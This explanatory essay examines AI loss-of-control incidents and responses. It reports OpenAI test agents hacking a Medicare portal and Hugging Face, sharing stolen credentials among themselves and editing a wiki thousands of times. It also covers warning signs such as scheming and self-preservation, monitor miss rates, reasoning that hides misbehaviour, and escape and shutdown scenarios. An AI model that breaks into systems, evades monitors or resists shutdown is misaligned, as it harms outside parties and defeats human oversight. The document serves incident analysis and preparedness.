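An OpenAI agent accessed public and non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gives the fullest timeline. OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing old activity after the Hugging Face incident, but delayed reporting it because it wanted to send a complete account. It then emailed a public inbox that officials checked once a day. They read the message on 11 September, told the national cyber agency on 15 September and asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

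The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays in his own government too. Of the 84 days between the breach and the email, OpenAI was unaware of the problem for about 58 and knew but said nothing for about 26. Better monitoring could shorten the first period, but only a duty to report, or a more open company, would shorten the second.

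By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). OpenAI rated two of the latest four as critical, yet took months to discover and disclose them. It publishes these cases under a voluntary framework covering unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AIs (Hürriyet Daily News, *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*). Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States wouldn't cover these events.

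A company that decides for itself what to publish can leave out what outsiders would want to know. OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to the German wiki, and the company did not disclose this because it considered the incident similar to ones it had already shared (Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). Anthropic and Meta have also admitted that their models hacked real systems during tests, and a company that investigates thoroughly will find more to report. The 19 cases therefore don't show that OpenAI's agents are worse than other companies' agents.

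Most of these agents were easy to notice once somebody looked. They left notes, crashed a service and edited public pages thousands of times. An AI trying to stay hidden would presumably avoid this. Suppliers had little reason to be suspicious, because these agents, like the ones METR had warned about, were using computers that their developer already paid for.

OpenAI argues that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The monitors read the reasoning a model writes as it works, but nobody had been running them on these tests. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI has improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident, so they may do worse on something unfamiliar. OpenAI also found that its next model, Astra, reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour in its written reasoning.

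### Warning signs

In February the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, published *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), which proposes seven signs that people might be losing control of an AI. The approach comes from intelligence agencies, which list the signs of an approaching threat in advance and then look for evidence of each.

| Indicator | What the AI does |
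|---|---|
| Scheming | Pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate |
| Manipulation | Exploits vulnerable users, or works with other AIs to get around human control |
| Deception | Systematically misleads people |
| Self-preserving behaviour | Tries to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtains access, permissions or human help beyond its limits |
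| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursues a goal that nobody intended |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually becomes less reliable in use |

Suppliers would mostly see only unauthorised resource acquisition, for example when a customer's identity turns out to be false. Detecting the others generally requires examining the AI or talking to the people using it, so its developer and users would have the best chance of noticing them.

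The institute also proposes warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, people have seen the signs only in research and controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in ordinary use, and level 3 covers repeated ones. At level 4, incidents are widespread, several signs appear together, or the AI has done measurable harm. At level 5, controls have failed and the harm is large.

The Hugging Face incident doesn't fit this scale well. It began in a controlled test, which suggests level 1, but it harmed another company, which suggests level 4. Tkeshelashvili and her co-authors published the scale before the incident and took no position on what level the world had reached. They warn that by level 4, companies may already have deployed an AI widely, and it may act faster than people can respond. So it would be a mistake to wait until level 4 to decide who should do what.

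### Who can give the order

OpenAI's staff had the authority to stop the test on 27 June but didn't think they needed to. The company is now writing clearer rules about when staff must pass on a concern, who must respond, and who can stop or restart a test.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, found that governments also lack a clear threshold for when losing control of an AI should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that developers rehearse their procedures regularly, and that governments consider mandatory incident reports and protect employees who raise concerns.

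Another RAND project looked at how officials might decide what to do. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which rogue AI agents carry out a global cyberattack. Participants acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis. They had to work out what the attack meant for national security, discuss the options and recommend a response.

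The participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they thought China, terrorists or a rogue AI was behind the attack. If China were responsible, for example, the United States might threaten to retaliate. If an AI were acting alone, the United States might need China's help to shut down servers there, and a threat would make that help less likely. Many participants also thought an AI that had spread as widely as the one in the scenario might be nearly impossible to stop. They wanted faster ways to analyse an attack, sturdier infrastructure and a detailed plan made in advance.

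OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face's announcement to establish that its own agents were involved, even though it had the logs. A government without those logs would probably need longer. But some measures make sense whoever is responsible. Closing the accounts an attacker is using would help against either a Chinese hacker or a rogue AI, so officials could do that first while analysts looked for the source.

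Several authorities could help to cut off a cloud customer, though none has a power designed for this purpose:

| Who | What they can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company | Suspend a customer that breaks its terms of service or threatens security | It must notice the problem or believe a warning |
| An American court | Order a company to stop illegal activity, or let officials seize servers | Somebody must first bring evidence |
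| The US president | Block dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency | This may not cover an AI using an American company |
| The European Commission | Require a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model | The power applies to developers, not cloud companies |
| The Chinese government | Restrict communications in a region during a major security incident | It applies only within China |

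Courts can act quickly and don't always need to know who the culprit is. In 2011 the US Justice Department sued 13 unnamed people who were running Coreflood, a large network of infected computers, and a court let officials replace the servers that controlled it. An old US law lets the president close communications facilities in wartime or under threat of war, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers the internet.

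The fastest way to stop the AI in the United States is probably for an official to call the cloud company and ask it to suspend the account under its terms of service. This could work within minutes for a small customer using a false name. The company would be more reluctant to suspend a large customer, because the customer could sue if the official was wrong. A law that protected companies from such lawsuits when they acted on an official warning would help.

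### How the cost rises with delay

If OpenAI had stopped the test on 27 June, it would have lost some test results. After the intrusion, the company paused some of its training, moved staff to security work and put its largest planned training run on hold.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts the possible responses by how much disruption they would cause. The mildest would affect at most one data centre. Stronger ones would shut down cloud regions, cut network connections or disable robots. The most drastic would shut down power and production over wide areas, which could interrupt food, water and medical supplies for billions of people.

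The paper also distinguishes cases in which people could regain control, but only with extreme losses, from cases in which they could not regain it at all. Governments need response plans for the first kind. For the second, they can only act beforehand, by making sure that people keep some means of stopping the AI. For example, robots could be built to stop working unless people regularly renewed their permission, and power stations could keep physical switches that no software can override. These measures would let people regain control in some cases where they otherwise could not, though still with extreme losses. They would be most useful during the transitional phase, because an AI that still needed people's power stations would have to leave the switches in place or find a way around the people guarding them.

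Gruetzemacher suggests taking a drastic measure once an AI has done about as much damage as the measure would do. This rule works badly against an AI that stays quiet until it is strong, as in Bostrom's scenario, because the damage that would justify the measure would come too late. Officials would do better to consider the harm they could prevent. If an AI might cause $10 trillion of damage, shutting down a country's internet at a cost of $100 billion would be worthwhile if it had more than a 1% chance of preventing it, while closing a single account at a cost of $10,000 would need only a chance of more than one in a billion. Officials therefore need much less evidence for an early, narrow cutoff than for a late, broad one.

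Michael Vermeer of RAND examined three last resorts in a November 2025 study, which Gruetzemacher discusses. All three would be hard to carry out or dangerous:

- **An electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear explosion high above the Earth can damage electronics over a large area. But even at a height of 400 km, it would reach only the region within its line of sight, about 3% of the planet's surface. It would also damage the grid, hospitals and communications there, while some protected computers might survive.
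- **An internet shutdown.** Vermeer considers a complete global shutdown particularly difficult. Tens of thousands of separate organisations run the internet's networks, and they would struggle to coordinate without it. An AI inside a working data centre could also keep running offline.
- **Specialised AI.** One AI could hunt the rogue one, or many simple programs could compete with it for computing power. The hunter might need as much freedom as its target, so people could lose control of that too. Vermeer is unsure whether the simple programs could compete well enough.

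A partial internet shutdown could still slow an AI down, and Gruetzemacher thinks a hunting AI might be more useful for cleaning up afterwards. Some cleanup would be essential, because the AI could start again from any copies that survived on disks or home computers as soon as people restored the power and networks.

Gruetzemacher points to a short period after a capable AI has escaped but before it has spread to many computers, when it would still rely on a few servers that somebody could find and switch off. The Hugging Face agents never tried to set themselves up independently. An AI that did try might need only hours or days, whereas OpenAI took weeks to understand what its agents were doing.

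If an AI opposes people, the paper recommends that officials take increasingly strong measures and keep each one in place until they are sure it has worked. For an accident involving several AIs, it recommends automatic circuit breakers that people can quickly reset. But officials may not know which of the two they are facing, just as RAND's participants didn't know who had attacked. The Hugging Face agents, for example, deliberately broke into another company, but did so to pass a test.

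### When society relies on the AI

People may depend on an AI too much to shut it down, even while it still needs them. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation can keep the legal authority and physical access to switch off an AI but have no workable alternative to it. For example, a hospital group might use an AI to assign beds, order medicines and check prescriptions, and lay off most of the staff who used to do this work. Its managers could still switch the AI off, but patients might suffer within hours.

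When people and an AI depend on each other, the side that can last longer without the other has the advantage. Without new chips, an AI could keep more than half of its hardware running for a year at IBM's failure rates, while hospitals that rely on the AI might manage for a day without it. A threat to stop supplying chips would be hard to believe, even though the AI would eventually fail without them. People could therefore lose leverage as they came to rely on AI more, even if the AI became no more self-sufficient.

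The main reply is that organisations can reduce this cost by keeping alternatives ready. Suppose a bank's AI is behaving suspiciously. The bank would lose $50 million by stopping it for a day, and expects $20 million of harm from leaving it running, so it would probably keep the AI on. If a simpler system could do 70% of the work, stopping the AI would cost only $15 million, and the bank would have good reason to stop it. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend fallback systems, staff who keep their skills and tested procedures for switching over.

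Some industries already prepare for shutdowns. Netflix built a program that randomly shuts down its servers during working hours, so its engineers have to design services that keep running when servers fail. American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if prices fall by 7%, and they did so four times in March 2020. Traders accepted these halts partly because they were short and everyone knew the rules in advance.

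Still, coping without AI for 15 minutes is weak evidence that an organization could cope for a month. A fallback is also useless if it runs on another copy of the same AI or needs the same cloud region. Keeping spare systems and trained staff costs money that competitors may not spend, so regulators may have to require it, as many require hospitals to have backup generators. Gruetzemacher recommends similar preparations for whole countries, starting with food, medicines and power. Leaders would be more willing to order a shutdown if they knew people could get through it, and an AI planning a takeover would have more reason to take the threat of a shutdown seriously.

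### Automatic shutdown

AI companies are building systems that detect suspicious behaviour and stop agents, but there is no single off switch, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. A capable AI may run on many computers at once, so companies combine several defences.

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, staff must then pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company is also working on systems that would end a test automatically if nobody responded, and it eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems. Responses need to be fast. On 11 July, agents extracted confidential data from Hugging Face and posted its credentials for other agents to use 26 minutes later. If staff took the full hour, an AI could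 also copy itself to another provider.

Anthropic uses AI to monitor its agents, flag suspicious behaviour and delay risky actions. In tests described in its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, the monitors missed 20 of the 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten. Salesforce sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can stop one request, one agent or a company's whole account by blocking the credentials that agents need. Salesforce says the block holds even if an agent tries to get around it, but it would be less useful against an agent that had obtained other credentials.

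False alarms limit how much people can leave to automatic shutdown. If a company ran a million agent sessions a day and its monitor wrongly stopped one in 10,000, it would interrupt 100 harmless sessions a day. This would annoy customers, but they could restart their sessions. A monitor that wrongly shut down a whole data centre even once a month would soon lose its owner's trust, and staff might disable it. Automatic shutdown is therefore most practical for single agents and tests. Gruetzemacher would generally leave the most drastic measures to people, and wants circuit breakers to disconnect the AI by default if someone tampers with them.
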